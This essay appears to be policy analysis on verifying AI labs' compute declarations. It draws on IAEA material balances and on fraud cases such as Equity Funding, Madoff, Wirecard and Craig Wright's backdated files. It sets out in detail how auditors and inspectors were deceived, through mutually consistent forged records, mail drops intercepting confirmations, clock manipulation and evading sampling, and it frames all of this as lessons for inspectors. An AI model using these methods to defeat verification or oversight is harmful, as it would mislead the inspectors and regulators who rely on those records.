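*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the IAEA's tools and looks for an AI equivalent of each. It credits the IAEA system's success to comparing separate streams of information, and recommends that AI verification combine open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks such as inspections or compute monitoring. Of the three tools it examines in detail, it rates a public database of open-source information as the most feasible, because nobody would need a lab's consent to build one. But much of the proposed content, such as model announcements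 and corporate disclosures, would come from the labs and so would not be independent of their declarations. Shipping data on computing hardware would be more useful.

### Material unaccounted for

At plants that handle large amounts of plutonium, the IAEA also relies on a regular calculation called a material balance:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

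This is a residual, like the 17 tons of growth media missing in Iraq. For countable items, the residual should be zero, and any other figure needs investigating. But a reprocessing plant handles liquids and powders, some of which stick to equipment. Every measurement also has an error, so the residual is rarely zero even when the operator is honest.

The usual measure of this error is the standard deviation of the balance. If nothing is missing, the balance will fall within two standard deviations of zero about 95 percent of the time. For plutonium reprocessing, the IAEA expects a standard deviation of about 1 percent of the material. A plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between two stocktakings therefore has a standard deviation of about 10 kg. That is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as a significant quantity, roughly enough for one bomb.

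Suppose someone removes 8 kg, and the IAEA investigates any balance more than two standard deviations from zero, which here means 20 kg. The theft shifts the expected balance to 8 kg, so the measured balance will exceed the threshold about 12 percent of the time. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the chance is between 1 and 2 percent. The theft would have to be about 36 kg to have a 95 percent chance of detection at the 20 kg threshold.

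More frequent balances work well for detecting a sudden theft, since the error on one month's 83 kg is less than 1 kg. Detecting a slow theft requires adding up the monthly results, and their errors partly cancel only if they are random. If an instrument always understates the plutonium in the waste, the total error grows every month.

The thief in this example falsifies no records, not even the lower closing stock, and relies on measurement error to explain the loss. An operator could instead leave the stolen material in the books. The formula would then balance, and inspectors could discover the theft only by measuring the containers themselves. An operator could also overstate an outflow such as discarded waste, as Iraq did with its destroyed missiles. A balance close to zero is therefore weak evidence unless inspectors have checked the figures behind it.

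### The missing 206 kg at Tokai

Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant had an innocent discrepancy far larger than any suspected in North Korea. In January 2003, Dawn reported that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, which was 206 kg (about 25 significant quantities) less than the estimated amount in the fuel.

By April the Japanese government had explained most of the gap, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). The government found that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste and 29 kg had decayed, probably mostly into americium, the same change used to date North Korea's samples. Another 12 kg had probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes. This left 59 kg unexplained, still seven significant quantities but less than 1 percent of the plant's output. Part of the problem was that the expected total was an estimate, since it is hard to calculate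 how much plutonium a reactor has produced.

The IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. Its own samples of the liquid waste had differed from the operator's figures, and it had told Japan about the differences in 1998. These differences support the government's largest correction, but they do not rule out a small theft, because several stolen kilograms could be among the remaining 59. The IAEA's confidence must have rested partly on other evidence, such as its inspections of the plant since 1977.

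North Korea's undeclared plutonium may have amounted to only a few grams, but it was much stronger evidence of a false declaration than the 206 kg shortfall at Tokai. Poor measurement of waste can easily produce a 3 percent shortfall like Tokai's, but it is much harder to see how it could make one reprocessing campaign look like three.

### What an AI lab can count and measure

Accelerators are countable items, so their balance should come to exactly zero. Krawec proposes a hardware inventory report, modeled on the itemized lists of nuclear material that countries send the IAEA. It would cover chips, servers, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment, and would stay confidential. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to require it. Inspectors would also have to check the list against the machines. The IAEA sometimes inspects several sites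 at once so that a country can't get the same material counted twice by moving it between them. Inspectors may need to do the same with chips, or record serial numbers.

Electricity is more like plutonium in solution, because the balance always has some error. If the error is a fixed percentage of the total, a prohibited run of a given size is harder to detect in a larger lab. The earlier cluster of 10,000 accelerators supplies 7.2 million accelerator-hours a month. If inspectors could balance its energy use with a standard deviation of 1 percent, or 72,000 accelerator-hours, a prohibited run of a million hours would stand out clearly. In a cluster ten times as large, the standard deviation would be 720,000, and the same run would fall below the two-standard-deviation threshold of 1.44 million. Inspectors could reduce the problem by balancing each building separately.

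North Korea's plutonium could be dated from its radioactive decay, even if nobody had recorded the date at the time. AI lab records can't be dated this way. The surviving files carry dates, but past computation leaves nothing that decays at a known rate to check them against. A commitment can date a record, but only if the lab lodged it at the time.

A material balance doesn't work for files either. Plutonium that leaves one container has to be somewhere else, but a lab can copy a model many times or delete it without changing any other total.

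The comparison between plutonium and waste applies better to AI labs. Training a model takes computation, so if inspectors find a model that none of the declared runs could have produced, there should be an undeclared run, unless the lab got the model from someone else. But estimating how much computation a model required is much less exact than measuring isotopes, and a lab could claim it had found a more efficient way to train.

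## Equity Funding: forged records that agreed with one another

Unlike plutonium, a life insurance policy consists of little but records, so a dishonest insurer can invent one with paperwork alone. The Equity Funding Corporation of America, a financial company in Los Angeles, did this on a large scale until it collapsed in April 1973. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975) explains how. At the end of 1972 the company's books showed $3.2 billion of life insurance in force, of which about $2.1 billion was fictitious.

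### How an invented policy earned real money

Equity Funding's main product combined mutual fund shares with life insurance. A customer might buy $1,000 of shares, borrow $400 against them and use the loan to pay the first year's premium. One subsidiary sold these packages and recorded the loans, while another issued the policies. The insurer received no cash from the customer, only an entry in its account with the other subsidiary.

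The insurer then passed many of its policies to reinsurers, insurance companies that take on another insurer's future claims in exchange for most of the later premiums. The reinsurers paid about 80 cents in cash for every dollar of first-year premium, including premiums on fictitious policies. The company had been recording fictitious customer loans since perhaps 1964. In 1969 it began to invent policies as well, presumably to support its share price.

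### What had to agree

Adding names to the list of policies was not enough, because real policies would have changed many other records. According to the AICPA committee, the company adjusted these to fit:

| What real policies would have produced | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Files with applications and medical reports | Forged a file when auditors selected the policy, or showed them one from a terminated policy |
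| A liability for future benefits | Calculated it on all the supposed insurance that it had not reinsured |
| Commissions, credit reports and medical fees | Inflated these expenses to keep their normal ratio to premiums |
| Cancellations and deaths | Invented terminations and death claims, largely to deceive the reinsurers |
| State taxes on premiums | Paid the taxes |
| New business throughout the year | Used a computer to spread the false entries over the year |

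Outsiders held records of the taxes, but an examiner who compared the insurer's premiums with a state's tax receipts could have found a perfect match, because the company had supplied the figures for both. The reinsurers' lists of policies had the same weakness.

In 1972, and perhaps earlier, the company used computers to rebuild the insurer's journals, policy files and general ledger for the entire year, because recording all the fictitious business in one month might have aroused suspicion. The committee noted that clerks could have done this by hand, but only with "an enormous amount of clerical work". With AI, such work now takes far less labor. A copy of the ledger made earlier in the year and kept outside the company would have exposed the rebuilding.

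People still had to make the policy files. *Those daring young con men of equity funding* (Robertson, 1973) describes a small office where a few young women produced applications and health records, apparently without understanding why. The company wanted a file for every false policy, but the office was far from finished when the fraud came out. Forging files on request works only if the forgers learn which policies the auditors have chosen and have time to prepare. An inspector should therefore allow as little time as possible between choosing a sample and seeing the records.

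### Why the fraud had to grow

A fictitious policy brought in cash once. From the second year on, the insurer owed the reinsurer 90 percent of a renewal premium that no customer was paying, and it raised the money by inventing more policies and reinsuring those.

A rough calculation shows how fast this had to grow. Let P be the yearly premiums on the fictitious policies in force, and suppose that 15 percent of them lapse each year. The insurer then owes 0.9 × 0.85P, or about 0.77P, the following year. New fictitious policies bring in 80 cents per dollar of premium, so it needs about 0.96P of them. The new total is

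0.85P + 0.96P = 1.81P

The fraud has to grow by about 80 percent a year to cover its own costs. An accountant who estimated this in more detail for Robertson found that a company starting with $1 million of such premiums would be claiming over $7 billion of fictitious insurance by the tenth year.

More people also learned of the fraud. The computer listed the false policies under "Department 99", which the company described as a mass-marketing operation. Some data-processing employees knew that nobody ever mailed bills to Department 99's customers. Robertson estimates that at least two dozen lower-ranking employees eventually suspected something serious.

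The AICPA committee argued that larger frauds are generally easier to detect because they affect more accounts, last longer and involve more people who might talk. But it added that skillful collusion could still hide a very large one.

### Where the records disagreed

The company took less care with the loans than with the policies. The subsidiary that recorded the loans and the insurer that recorded the policies inflated their figures separately. Invented policies in the insurer's books had no matching loans in the subsidiary's, so the balances between the affiliates did not agree. At the end of 1972, the parent company closed a $24 million gap by transferring nonexistent bonds to the insurer. To support them, it also needed brokers' notices, interest payments and a bank's confirmation, which it arranged to sign itself.

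An auditor also could not trace an individual premium to a cash payment, because the affiliates settled their accounts in lump sums through the parent. The only separate evidence that a customer had paid was the loan note, which the other subsidiary kept.

A general ledger contains a control account for loans, a single total that should equal the sum of the individual loans. The forgers raised this total without adding loans to match. By the end of 1972, $61 million of it, or 61 percent, was fictitious. When the auditors asked for a list of the loans that year, the company printed the genuine ones repeatedly until they added up to the inflated total. To hide the repetition, it left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each five-digit loan number.

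Robertson reports that this turned about 20,000 customer accounts into 50,000, from which the auditors chose 2,000 to check. A random sample of that size should have contained about 60 pairs of duplicates, and full loan numbers would have revealed them. An inspector of an AI lab should therefore insist on complete job numbers and, if possible, extract the job log personally.

The company also recorded a residual as an asset, with no list to support it. The $1.9 million supposedly due from sales agents was just an unexplained difference between a control account and the detailed records.

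One contradiction in Equity Funding's sales figures was public for years. Equity Funding said it had sold $226.3 million of life insurance in 1966, mostly policies of another company, Pennsylvania Life. But Pennsylvania Life reported in its own prospectus that Equity Funding had sold only $58.6 million of its policies. According to Robertson, no auditor or regulator seems to have noticed the contradiction until the magazine *Barron's* reported it in April 1973.

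### Why the auditors missed it

The fraud went undetected partly because no single firm audited the whole company. Until 1972, one firm audited the insurer while another audited the parent and most of the other subsidiaries, according to Markun (1978), in *In the Matter of The Boston Company Institutional Investors, Inc*. The insurer's auditors took the premiums credited by its affiliates as the best proof that the policyholders existed. To test those premiums, they would have needed the loan records at another subsidiary.

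The auditors also didn't write to policyholders. A policy is a liability, and they saw little reason for a company to exaggerate its liabilities. The reinsurance payments gave Equity Funding a reason, but the usual audit procedures didn't account for them. Fred Levin, the executive in charge of insurance, forbade such letters anyway, saying they would upset the salesmen.

A third firm, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell, came closer. In early 1971, while checking policies for one of the reinsurers, it found problems with more than 20 percent of its sample. It then wrote to the salesmen instead of the policyholders and got 49 confirmations from 66 letters. On the next visit, company officials said they were too busy to help, and the accountants left and never returned.

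The parent company's auditors finally telephoned policyholders in late March 1973, a check that took a few days and required no knowledge of computers. They reached 35 policyholders, and only six confirmed their policies.

The AICPA committee concluded that customary procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. The institute had an interest in defending its standards, but the conclusion is hard to dispute for the loans. The committee's first recommended steps were to produce the loan list under the auditor's control, with names and full numbers, and reconcile it with the ledger. In May 1975 a jury convicted three of the accountants involved with the company.

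### The former employee and the bank

The fraud came out because Ronald Secrist, whom the company had fired in February 1973, described it to New York's insurance department and to a financial analyst on March 7. Examiners from Illinois arrived at the insurer on March 12, and one from California joined them on March 16. Although they had been told what to look for and had the company's books, they had not found a single false policy by March 30, according to *Statement of the Honorable Ray Garrett, Jr* (Garrett, 1973), the testimony of the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator.

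That afternoon the Illinois examiners went to the Chicago bank that supposedly held the insurer's bonds and learned that it had never had them. Asking the bank produced the hard evidence that more than two weeks of examining the company's own records had not.

Insiders do not always disclose what they know. In 1971 the SEC followed up a report of misstated assets by questioning present and former financial staff, who revealed nothing improper. According to a staff memorandum that Garrett included, at least one of them had withheld information and apparently tried to get money from the company for keeping quiet.

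### Madoff's missing shares

The New York broker Bernard Madoff ran a similar forgery with shares instead of policies. His firm sent clients confirmations and statements for trades it had not made, and paid withdrawals with other clients' money. The firm produced both kinds of document, so their agreement would not have shown that the trades were real. But the Depository Trust Company kept its own records of the shares that US brokers held.

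Consultants made the comparison after Madoff confessed in December 2008. According to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), confirmations for one client implied holdings of 35,682,300 shares in 14 companies on January 26, 2005. The depository showed 90,200 shares of those companies in the firm's account, about 0.25% of that number, and most of these probably belonged to a separate part of Madoff's business.

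The consultants also checked four days of trading in the same stocks for another client, and the statements showed 2 to 12 times as much trading as Madoff's whole firm had reported to the market. These US records would not have included trades in Europe, where Madoff claimed to do some of his trading. But the consultants thought the European market for American shares was too small to explain the difference.

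The SEC had several chances to make such a check. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), the SEC inspector general's account to the Senate, describes a 1992 examination in which staff looked at depository records but obtained them from Madoff. Later examiners drafted a letter asking an industry regulator for trading data but never sent it because they thought reviewing the data would take too long. In 2005, a bank that Madoff had named replied that the account showed no transactions in the period, and nobody followed up.

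Madoff gave the SEC his firm's depository account number in 2006 and expected it to uncover the fraud the next Monday, but the SEC never called the depository, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*.

Madoff's story was inconsistent. Examiners heard that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15", and noticed settlement dates that didn't match standard market timing. They mostly asked Madoff to explain. A suspect can usually offer some explanation for a contradiction within his own records, but Madoff would have had much more trouble explaining 35 million missing shares.

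### What a false job record would need

In one respect, an AI lab would find a forgery easier to sustain than Equity Funding did, because a false entry in a job log does not create a debt and so does not force the lab to invent a larger false entry the next year. Hiding a single run might take little further work once the lab had altered the relevant records.

A lab that kept up a deception over several inspections would need to forge more records. Suppose it says that 2,000 accelerators spent six months serving a customer that does not exist. An inspector can ask for the contract and for each month's usage records, invoices and incoming payments, then check the payments with the bank. If the lab says instead that the machines were training a permitted model, the inspector can ask for the model's checkpoints and for later work that used it. With either claim, the lab has another set of records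 to keep consistent at the next inspection.

Although agreement between the lab's own records proves little, comparing them is still worthwhile because discrepancies can reveal a great deal. Equity Funding's two subsidiaries failed to coordinate their false entries, and a lab's computing and finance departments might fail in the same way. The inspector should collect both sets of records before asking about either, so that the departments have no time to make them match.

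The inspector needs the right to get outside figures directly from whoever keeps them. Madoff's clients and their auditors had no legal right to the depository's records, and the SEC could have obtained them but did not ask.

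## Wirecard and the Gujarat audits: sources controlled by the party being checked

Asking an outsider directly works only if the outsider is free to contradict the organization being checked and the reply really comes from them. For years, the German payments company Wirecard gave its auditors outside confirmations of its money. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion of this money, supposedly in Asian trust accounts, probably did not exist.

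### Partner, trustee, bank

Wirecard handled card payments for merchants. It said that three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines did the same for customers it referred to them. Each partner kept a commission and owed Wirecard the rest of the fees. According to KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), the three Wirecard subsidiaries that dealt with these partners accounted for most of the group's operating profit.

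Little of that profit reached Wirecard's ordinary bank accounts. Wirecard had promised to cover any of the partners' losses, for example from cancelled payments. It said the partners therefore paid most of what they owed into accounts that a trustee held as security.

The *Financial Times* questioned whether the business was real, and in October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG to investigate. KPMG tried to follow the money from Wirecard's books back to the merchants:

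| Link in the chain | What Wirecard could show | What KPMG could not get |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants | Account names with totals | Their contracts with the partners; transaction data for 2016 to 2018 |
| Partners | Emailed statements, balance confirmations, screenshots | Access to the partners' databases |
| Trustee | Letters stating a single balance | A list of the payments into the accounts |
| Banks | Copies of statements and letters for the newest accounts | Any trust account statement for 2016 to 2018; a letter sent directly to KPMG |

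The documents agreed well, mostly because Wirecard had copied the figures in its books from the other documents. It recorded its revenue from the partners' statements. Each quarter it updated the trust balances by entering whatever sum brought them to the total in the trustee's letter. This method left almost no chance of a difference between the books and the letters, and KPMG found none.

Only the trustee vouched for about €1 billion of the payments from 2016 to 2018. KPMG traced another €85 million to bank statements, but these came from Wirecard Bank, which Wirecard owned. The statements were better evidence, because a regulated bank has more to lose from forging a statement than a small trustee does, but they were still not independent.

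The trustee ended its relationship with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, around the time KPMG started work, and stopped answering questions. It recommended a law firm as its successor, and the money supposedly moved to new accounts at two other banks. The board resolution appointing the law firm is dated February 20, 2020, months after the firm had taken over. KPMG saw no evidence that Wirecard had checked the reliability of either trustee.

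### The letters and the banks' own answers

KPMG's staff visited the new banks in March 2020. At one, a branch employee told them the balances belonged to Wirecard. The copies of the account statements, however, named only the law firm. Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, then supplied scans of letters in which both banks named Wirecard companies as the beneficiaries.

In one bank's letter, the balance of each account was €1,000 lower than in the account statements. KPMG was told that the law firm had deposited €1,000 of its own to open each account, and that the bank had left this out of the letter because it didn't belong to Wirecard. This reasonably explained the €1,000, but it didn't show that the rest of the money was in the accounts.

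KPMG wanted letters directly from the central office that handles such requests at each bank. It had not received them when it reported on April 27, which it attributed to the pandemic. It concluded that it could not say whether the revenues existed.

In *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published six days later, Wirecard cited the partners' and trustees' confirmations as evidence and said that the investigation had confirmed none of the public accusations. It also said that KPMG had proved the existence of 97 percent of its clients "beyond doubt". KPMG had taken a list of 33 companies from Wirecard and found 32 of them in public company registers, which can establish that a company exists but not that it was a customer.

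The *Financial Times* had instead approached the supposed customers itself. Of 34 customers named in leaked Wirecard records, it found that eight had shut down by the time of the transactions, and another 15 said they had never heard of the partner. KPMG's research largely supported the newspaper on seven of the eight. Wirecard replied that the names were labels for groups of customers. KPMG asked for a key to the labels for 2016 to 2018 but never got one.

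In June, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were false. Wirecard announced on June 18 that EY could not confirm the €1.9 billion, about a quarter of the company's total assets, and filed for insolvency a week later. The Bank of the Philippine Islands suspended an employee whose signature appeared on one of the documents, which showed that KPMG had been right not to accept confirmation from a branch.

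The criminal trial in Munich began in December 2022 and has not yet reached a verdict. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020. He says that the partner business was real and that others diverted the profits without his knowledge. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Milliardenbetrug*, the presiding judge said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the business existed or that anyone had diverted its profits. One of Braun's two co-defendants, Oliver Bellenhaus, has confirmed the main charges. Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026) gives January 14, 2027, as the date for the verdict.

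### 200 million matching records

The judge's statement also bears on the most reassuring result in KPMG's report. In April 2020 Wirecard handed over more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements for that month and found differences of at most 0.017 percent. Its interim analysis raised no significant doubts about the data's authenticity.

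If the partner business did not exist, those records cannot have been what Wirecard said they were. They came from Wirecard's own platform, so neither their number nor their close match with the statements made them independent, since someone could have prepared either from the other. KPMG still planned to compare the records with payments into the trust accounts and to ask a sample of merchants about their transactions. These were much stronger tests, provided KPMG found the merchants' addresses itself.

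### Who supplied the bank's address

A forger can fake a bank's confirmation without controlling the bank by getting the auditor to write to an address the forger controls. Equity Funding, the insurer that forged its own policies, did this to support bonds that didn't exist. It set up a mail drop in Chicago under a name similar to that of the bank supposedly holding the bonds. The auditors wrote to that address, and the company's own people answered.

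Equity Funding had also used foreign shell companies. It borrowed money, kept the debt off its books, and moved the cash through a series of transfers so it could record it as customers' loan repayments. A bank could truthfully have confirmed that the cash had arrived, so an auditor would have had to find out who had sent it to expose the deception.

Russell Wasendorf, the owner of Peregrine Financial Group, a futures broker in Iowa, forged bank statements for nearly 20 years. On them he listed a post office box he controlled as the bank's address. When auditors and regulators mailed confirmation forms there, he collected them, filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and sent them back.

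In 2012 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulator, began using an electronic service that sent its questions straight to the banks, so Wasendorf could no longer intercept them. He confessed that July, and regulators found that about $200 million of customers' money was missing. A court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

The electronic service worked because Wasendorf no longer chose where the confirmation request went. It would have been less useful against a dishonest trustee, who would have received the request and could have answered it falsely.

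### An experiment with pollution auditors

A real, separate audit firm can still report what its client wants. This is hard to measure because usually nobody knows what an honest auditor would have found. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured it in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid the auditors, although a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were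 evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years. Random assignment put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fee set in advance, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
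- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to re-measure a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To judge the old system, the researchers also had the colleges re-measure a sample of its plants near the end of the second year, without warning the auditors. Of the auditors' readings, 29 percent falsely put a plant within the legal limit. Many reported values were just below the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention than a very clean result.

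Under the new system, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 percent. The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. These plants had the most to fear from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

Duflo and colleagues found that firms working under both systems at once, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second, reported more truthfully when the new rules applied, so better auditors do not explain the difference. An inspector who has checked an auditor's qualifications and past record therefore still needs to know who is paying for this particular audit.

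The experiment tested all four parts together, so it does not show how much the common pool achieved by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, higher pay without re-measurement leaves room for a bribe, and re-measurement is a weak incentive if plants can still reward a lenient auditor by rehiring it. The result also comes from small and medium-sized factories in one state. An AI company would be a far more valuable client than any of them, which would probably increase the pressure on its auditor.

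*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on auditing AI, cites the Gujarat experiment and concludes that the audited organization should ideally neither choose nor pay its auditor. It also cites an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which monitors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) allows the client to pay the auditor, but recommends disclosing financial ties, limiting the other services an auditor may sell, and imposing waiting periods on staff who move between auditors and AI companies.

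These rules are sensible, but Gujarat gives reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough. Everyone there knew that the plants paid the auditors. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The AI companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire outside auditors will presumably choose and pay them too. It would be better to pay auditors from a common fund and assign them at random, but very few firms may be qualified to audit a frontier lab, and random assignment would make little difference if there were only two.

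### Six tests for common control

The cases suggest six things to check before treating two record systems as independent:

| Test | What to find out | What it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Does one party own both sources, perhaps through subsidiaries or shell companies? | Wirecard Bank's statements offered as outside evidence |
| Payment | Who pays the source, and could it lose business by giving an unwelcome answer? | Gujarat auditors reporting false passes |
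| Administrators | Can the same person change both sets of records, or grant someone else the right to? | One engineer editing the job log and the power archive |
| Software | Do both sources depend on the same program or login system? | An altered clock setting that shifts both records together |
| Data feed | Did one source copy its figures from the other, or both from a third? | Trust balances entered from the trustee's letters |
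| Contact address | Who told the examiner where to send the question? | Peregrine's post office box |

If two sources fail a test, their agreement deserves much less weight, and the examiner should look for another source that passes it.

The examiner also has to consider who answers the questions. A supplier's central records office is usually a better contact than the salesperson who handles the lab's account, for the same reason that KPMG preferred a bank's central office to a branch. It also helps to ask a question with a known answer, such as one about an order the examiner has already confirmed elsewhere, because an impostor who knows only what the lab declared may get it wrong.

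### Labs that own their data centers

If a lab owns its data center, most of the useful records fail the ownership test. The administrator test may be more informative, because large organizations often divide responsibility for computing, buildings and finance. An inspector can ask who has permission to change or delete entries in each system and, more importantly, who can grant that permission. If one login system controls all of them, whoever runs it may be able to access every record.

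Inspectors could also adapt the Gujarat re-measurements, but they would need their own sealed meters running in each hall from the start. A factory's emissions may be much the same ten days later, but nobody can go back and measure last week's electricity use. The lab would submit its readings first, and the inspectors would compare a random sample with their own.

They might not need a large sample. Suppose they check each reading with a probability of 20 percent, and the lab has falsified ten by more than the meters' margin of error. The chance that they check none of the ten is

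0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

so they have about an 89 percent chance of catching at least one. A single false reading would escape 80 percent of the time. Sampling is therefore better suited to a run that lasts for weeks than to a short experiment, and it works only if the lab can't predict which readings the inspectors will choose.

### Cloud companies that invest in labs

Several cloud companies have invested in the labs that rent from them, so they are less independent as outside sources than they appear. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. An investor could lose a great deal if an inspector found an undeclared run at a lab it partly owned.

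This is a conflict of interest, which is less serious than control. A shareholding doesn't let the lab edit the provider's records, and falsifying them would be a considerable risk for the provider. Its usage figures are used to calculate its revenue and taxes, so to remove a large job it might also have to hide the payment or invent another customer. The provider's metering records would probably still be among the best sources, though not as good as those of a provider with no stake.

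Payments are weaker evidence when a lab's cloud provider is also its investor. The lab may spend the investment on the provider's cloud service, or receive part of it as computing credits. The bill and the payment can then match without any money having come from outside the two companies. An inspector should get the accelerator-hours behind the bill from the provider instead of the lab's customer account.

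### State-owned utilities under a treaty

Under a treaty between states, the government itself may be hiding the run. It controls any state-owned utility, and a private one may be little more independent. Contacting the utility's real head office doesn't help, because that office would send the false answer. Inspectors would need sources beyond the government's reach, such as foreign chip suppliers, satellite images and their own meters.

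The inspectors' pay is easier to arrange. The IAEA pays its inspectors from a budget that its member states fund jointly, much like the pool in Gujarat. But a country can object to individual inspectors, which gives it some influence over who inspects it.

A meter that the inspectors own, seal and read would pass all six tests, but the state would still control the wiring around it. Before relying on the readings, inspectors would have to trace every cable into the building and look for generators, because a second supply could power a hidden run without passing through the meter.

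## COPA v Wright: backdated files and the evidence of clocks

A lab that writes or changes a record after the event has to give it a false date. This is easy because a file's date normally comes from the computer's clock, which the owner can set to any time. But other programs and machines also record times, and a forger may not know about all of those records.

Such times helped expose Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist who had publicly claimed since 2016 to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. An industry group, the Crypto Open Patent Alliance (COPA), asked the English High Court to declare that he was not. After a six-week trial in 2024, Mr Justice Mellor made that declaration and found forgery "on a grand scale", according to Wortley's *COPA v Wright* (2024). In the High Court's *COPA v Wright Identity Issue Judgment Appendix* (2024), Mellor upheld all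 of COPA's roughly 40 allegations of forgery. The Court of Appeal later rejected Wright's attempt to appeal, according to Protos' *Craig Wright COPA appeal rejected by UK court as meritless*.

### A 2007 disk image edited in 2023

Wright's evidence included a disk image, a complete copy of a computer's drive, from a machine at his former employer, the accounting firm BDO. He said he had captured it on October 31, 2007, and had not edited its documents since. It contained what looked like early work on Bitcoin. Wright said he had discovered the image in September 2023. On September 1, COPA had served a report by its forensic expert, Patrick Madden, that challenged Wright's earlier documents.

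Most of the image was genuine. But somebody had attached it to another computer, set that computer's clock to October 31, 2007, and added files. The second source that contradicted the files' dates was the file system's own housekeeping data:

- Transaction logs recorded extensive editing on September 17, 2023. The original computer ran Windows XP, which does not keep such logs.
- More than 165,000 user files carried the identifier of the original computer's user account. Another 71 documents had a different one, and these included every new document that supported Wright's claim.
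- Identifiers that Windows assigns during some file operations dated from September 17, 18 and 19, 2023. Between those sessions were others dated October 31, 2007, so whoever did the editing had evidently not kept the clock set back throughout.

Wright's own expert agreed with Madden that a user had edited the image in those three days. Madden also recovered a deleted earlier version, in which one document cited a paper from 2016. In the version Wright disclosed, a question mark had replaced the year. Wright blamed a hacker, but Mellor rejected that explanation.

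Wright controlled the whole drive, so its housekeeping data was not independent of the files. The data exposed him only because he failed to make all of it match. Madden could find the mismatch because he had the entire drive, including its deleted data. An inspector should likewise copy a lab's whole disk where possible, because an exported file lacks most of this evidence.

### Accounting entries typed in a decade late

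Wright also relied on screenshots from the accounting program MYOB that appeared to record Bitcoin transactions in 2009 and 2010. MYOB lets users give an entry any date, but its audit log recorded that somebody had typed these entries in on March 6 and 7, 2020. The bitcoin values in the entries also did not match bitcoin's actual value in 2009 and 2010.

Wright replied that he had only been copying old entries into a separate version of the program. He said his former solicitors, Ontier, had taken the screenshots before that, using login details he had given them in late 2019. Ontier contradicted him, saying it had received the details on March 9, 2020, and taken the screenshots that day and the next.

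Wright had meanwhile directed his own expert to a replacement set of MYOB records. The experts agreed that somebody had forged these in May or June 2023. Madden exposed the backdating by listing the entries in the order the database had received them. Some entries also carried the version numbers of very recent MYOB releases, which Wright attributed to software updates. But an update that relabeled old entries should have given them all the same version number.

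During the trial, Wright's wife sent his lawyers an email, apparently from December 2, 2019, in which Wright offered Ontier a login. Ontier's copy had arrived on February 18, 2024. Servers belonging to Google, the email-security company Mimecast and Ontier had each timestamped the message, all within about six seconds. Wright could set his own computer's clock but didn't control the servers' clocks, so their times are better evidence than anything on the BDO drive. A lab's messages to suppliers and cloud companies leave similar timestamps.

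### A 2007 proposal containing a 2019 timestamp

The third forgery was a proposal for a law dissertation, dated from June 18 to October 28, 2007, with passages resembling the paper that introduced Bitcoin. The file contained a hidden timestamp of August 18, 2019, from Grammarly, a writing assistant that did not exist in 2007. It also named fonts that their designers said they had not yet conceived by then. The histories of other companies' products thus contradicted the proposal's dates, as did a message on the chat service Slack, where Wright had posted a copy two hours after the Grammarly timestamp.

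Wright said that employees must have opened the old file on a shared system, and that this had added the newer features. According to Madden, opening the file alone could not have added them, and editing it would have updated the 2007 dates. A shared template could have put a Grammarly timestamp into many documents, but the timestamp would have been the same in each, and Madden found many different ones.

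The file also recorded a total editing time of 131 days, 21 hours and 50 minutes, almost the whole interval between its first and last dates. If that total were real, the document would have been open almost continuously for over four months. Someone could have produced the same total in minutes by moving the computer's clock forward while the document was open.

An anachronism proves only that a file in its present form is no older than the anachronistic feature, and the examiner has to know when that feature first became available. That date was less certain for the notepad used for some handwritten minutes dated August 2007. The manufacturer's print proof for the pad dated from November 2009, but on the last day of the trial Wright's barrister produced an archived web page that seemed to show it on sale in July 2009. Mellor assumed in Wright's favor that the pad had existed in 2008, and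 acknowledged that it might not have been safe to call the minutes a forgery if they were considered alone. He still found that they were forged, because of their contents and Wright's other forgeries.

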